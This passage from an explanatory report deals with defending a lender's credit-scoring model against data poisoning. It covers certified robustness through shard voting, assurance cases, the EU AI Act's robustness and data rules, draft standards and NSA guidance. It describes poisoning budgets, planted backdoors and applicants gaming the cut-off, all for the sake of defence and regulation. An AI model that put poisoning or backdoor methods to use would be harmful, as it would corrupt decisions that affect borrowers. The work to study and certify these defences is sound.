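The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, began a programme based on these ideas in 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025) describes the original plan, which was to contain powerful AI in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees of safety.

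The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine learning for this plan because it expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the needed abilities soon. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, writes that £18 million meant for that work went to tools for modelling and proof. She adds that countries had become less likely to agree in time to release powerful AI only through such a "gatekeeper", so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

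ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects will run to completion. It is instead spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents, are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's new focus is on software, where the modelling objection is weakest because a program's code largely defines what it does. ARIA does not give that objection as a reason for the change, and it still names electricity grids and clinical trials as possible uses. Hatfield-Dodds, too, supports using AI to write verified software, though he doesn't consider it a substitute for other safety work. Ammann also wants monitors that check, while a system is running, whether observations still fit its world model. A lender could learn from such a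 monitor that borrowers had stopped behaving as its model assumed, but only after enough of them had repaid or defaulted to reveal the change.

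## Assembling the case for use and meeting legal requirements

The lender now has a threat model, test results, certificates, officers to handle the uncertified cases and a few hard limits. Whoever approves the system, such as a risk committee or an outside assessor, has to know how these support each other and what would undermine them. An assurance case sets this out as a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) applies assurance cases to language models that have to resist attacks and comply with the EU's AI Act.

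### A short case for the lender

The lender might argue that the system should be allowed to approve home refinancing without an officer for the next year, because poisoning within the budget can't change those approvals and few applicants can get approved by gaming the system. The lender would not claim to meet the target of one failure in 20,000 decisions, since no audit of a single year's model could show that. The argument also doesn't cover refusals, because a hard limit sends every refusal to an officer.

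The lender assigns its records to 500 shards by broker, or by reference number if there was no broker, and its clerks can't edit either field. Under the threat model, two clerks can alter 50 records between them and five brokers can add any number. Each altered record and each broker affects one shard, so an approval has to withstand changes to 55 shards. An application with 310 votes for approval and 190 against can withstand 59, so it passes. Suppose half of the year's 2,000 refinancing applications pass.

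| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model (most likely to fail): at most 50 altered records and five dishonest brokers | Edit logs, the register of brokers, a comparison of the contractor's file with the originals | Nobody can edit the file without leaving a trace, and no broker has a second name |
| Tests: planted backdoors within the budget reverse no certified approval | Training runs with 0 to 1,000 altered records and 20 seeds | The copy used for testing works like the live system |
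| Certificates: 1,000 approvals withstand changes to 55 shards | The vote count for each application | No step shared by the 500 models learned anything from the file |
| Uncertified cases: officers decide the other 1,000 | Officers' results on hidden test cases | Officers have the original documents and enough time |
| Gaming: the cut-off allows for expected inflation | Estimates of what each change costs applicants, calls to employers | Gaming has not become cheaper since the lender made the estimates |
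| Monitoring: the lender notices new manipulation | Scores just above the cut-off, defaults by broker | Signs appear before the lender has made many more bad loans |

The tests are still useful for approvals that have a certificate. The proof rules out any attack within the budget reversing one of these approvals, so if a planted attack does, the lender's program must contain a mistake. For example, someone may have tuned the approval threshold on the whole file.

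The threat model is the most likely to fail because it depends on permissions and staff duties, which can change without the modelling team knowing. The failure would also be hard to notice, because the vote counts could look as convincing as before even if a clerk had altered 300 records. The gaming estimates will probably be somewhat wrong every year, but the lender may see scores bunch above the cut-off.

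Even if the lender is 99.9% confident in the budget, the remaining 0.1% doubt is 20 times its target failure rate. Doubts about separate assumptions also add up. If the lender is 99% sure of each of the six assumptions, the chance that all are true could be as low as 94%.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can learn a lot from how the lender answers a few questions.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
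| --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the budget, and on what evidence? | The fraud team, before anyone ran the certification, from a list of who can edit the file and how much they could change unnoticed | The model's developers, because most decisions pass at 25 records |
| Does the certificate cover the pretrained language model? | No, so staff type in the figures for refinancing from the original documents | Yes, because the supplier has certified its data |
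| What happens at retraining? | The lender repeats the tests, recalculates every certificate and reviews the budget | Last year's results still apply, because the code is the same |
| Who can see the decision rule? | All the branch staff, and probably the brokers, so the cut-off assumes that many applicants know it | Nobody outside the data team |
| How much accuracy did certification cost? | A comparison with one model trained on the whole file, with separate figures for defaulters and small groups | None, because most decisions have a certificate |

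The budget has to cover the whole file, because altered records stay in it from one year to the next. Suppose the clerks can alter 50 records every year and the file holds four years of loans. The budget is then 200 records, or 205 shards once the five brokers are included. An approval would need at least 456 of the 500 votes instead of 306. Far fewer approvals would pass, so the lender would gain more from checking old records against its payment history than from improving its models.

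The supplier's certificate in the second bad answer is a signed statement. In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), US and allied security agencies recommend asking for one, in which the supplier attests that its system is free of known compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign that and still deliver a model with a backdoor it knows nothing about.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI used for credit assessment as high-risk. A lender that develops its own system and puts it into service is the system's provider, and providers bear most of the Act's obligations. The main rule on manipulation, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate",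 measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning, and to control its effects.

"Where appropriate" leaves the provider to judge which measures its system needs, although an authority can disagree. The words "unauthorised third parties" describe an intruder better than they describe a clerk who has permission to edit the file, or the woman who borrowed from her sister and is applying in the ordinary way. The sentence about poisoning doesn't limit who the attacker can be, so a court could read that sentence more broadly.

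Other duties come closer to covering gaming. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that providers must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. The paper also finds Article 15's list of vulnerabilities poorly suited to AI agents. Article 15 separately requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A lender that retrains its model on the loans it approved has this problem, though annual retraining may not count as continuing to learn.

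According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data, and their assumptions about what the data measure. The lender should therefore ask whether a three-month average balance still measures ability to repay once applicants know that it counts. Data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The article doesn't mention poisoning, but a falsified label is an error whoever wrote it. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) links wrong labels and erroneous data to Article 10, and deliberate poisoning to Article 15.

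Neither article requires a proof. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes the duty in Article 15(5) as establishing cybersecurity measures against adversarial and poisoning attacks. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests robustness test reports, security tests such as simulated break-ins, and an alert system as evidence of compliance.

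A requirement for proofs could still develop without a change in the law. Recital 74, in the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level of robustness to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). If most lenders certified their decisions, a lender that only ran tests might fall short of that standard. This seems a long way off, since most defences in use have no proof.

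### Dates and technical standards

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. The new date for systems built into products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

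Standards matter because the Act is general. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that both the definition of robustness and the rules about it remain underspecified. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission has requested standards for Articles 9 to 15.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces the first published standard for the Act. Digital Policy Alert says it applies as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. It covers quality management under Article 17, so following it does not give a lender a presumption that its model resists poisoning.

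The standard for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, is a draft that went out for comment in May 2026. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to poisoning, on testing resistance to it, and on acceptance criteria. It also counts poisoned documents in a retrieval system as data poisoning. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may use another and justify it in their documentation.

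The draft standard does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks. This disclaimer does not prevent a lender from offering a certificate as evidence, since a certificate covers only attacks within a budget and makes no such guarantee either. The first version of the standard may also have weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a standard to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, in which case its drafters leave the reviewers' comments for the next version.

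### Official guidance and aviation rules

The NSA wrote its guidance with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is more specific than the Act, but voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages operators of critical infrastructure and others to review it.

The agencies recommend signing datasets digitally, recording every change in a log that nobody can rewrite, and aborting a training run if the database fails its certificate check. They also consider it necessary to re-verify a model whenever its developer adds new data. The signatures and logs would give the lender evidence for the clerks' budget, but they would not stop the haulage broker, whose records nobody has tampered with.

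Some of the other advice is less reliable. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but extra clean text did not stop the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. The agencies also treat slow changes in a system's performance as a likely sign of drift, meaning ordinary change in the data over time, and abrupt changes as a likely sign of an attack. The broker spread his applications over a year, so the lender might mistake his attack for drift. The agencies also recommend combining several models so that poison affects only some of them. Voting over shards uses the same idea, but combining models gives no provable protection unless each model learns from separate data.

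The guidance comes closest to recommending proofs in its table of security measures, which includes formal verification "when appropriate and possible". The agencies consider it impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data and call such filtering a best-effort task.

The FAA sets a maximum rate for each severity of failure, whereas the AI Act sets no maximum and instead requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A financial regulator could borrow the FAA's approach for software faults, but a lender couldn't use such a rate to estimate how many records an attacker might change. The regulator would need to specify separately how much manipulation a system must withstand.

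### Whether the law should require certificates

One argument for requiring certificates wherever a suitable method exists is that the present wording lets a provider choose its own tests. A lender could try a few weak attacks on its model, report that the model withstood them and call its measures appropriate. A certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried, and an inspector can recompute it from the vote counts. Applicants can't test the lender's model, so they depend on others having strong evidence. A legal requirement would also give suppliers a reason to build systems that allow proofs, as some developers of small neural networks already do.

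The main objection is that such a law would reward narrow threat models. A lender could meet the requirement by certifying its decisions against 25 altered records, and ignore the risk that a broker adds a thousand. It might also spend money on certification that would have prevented more harm if spent on calling employers about suspicious payslips.

Certification can also make a system less accurate, as splitting the data into more shards did in Levine and Feizi's tests. Suppose certification adds one percentage point to the lender's error rate, or 200 wrong decisions a year, whether or not anyone attacks. If an attack would cause 1,000 wrong decisions and certification would prevent them all, certification reduces expected errors only if the chance of an attack is above 20% a year. The threshold is lower if the attacker would target decisions where errors do the most harm, such as home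 refinancing. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how common poisoning is, and a lender that has never looked for poisoning has little evidence of how common it is.

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by setting the budget itself and requiring lenders to report their results, without setting a minimum. For example, every lender might have to publish the share of its decisions that withstand 50 altered records and one dishonest broker, along with its accuracy with and without certification. A lender could then keep a more accurate model that it can't certify, but it would have to show what protection it gave up. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting controls in proportion to risk, which would allow a larger budget for home refinancing than for store cards.

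A firm requirement makes more sense for hard limits. A lender can prove that its software never refuses refinancing without an officer's involvement, and this doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. The law would still have to ensure that the officer has enough time to disagree with the model's output.
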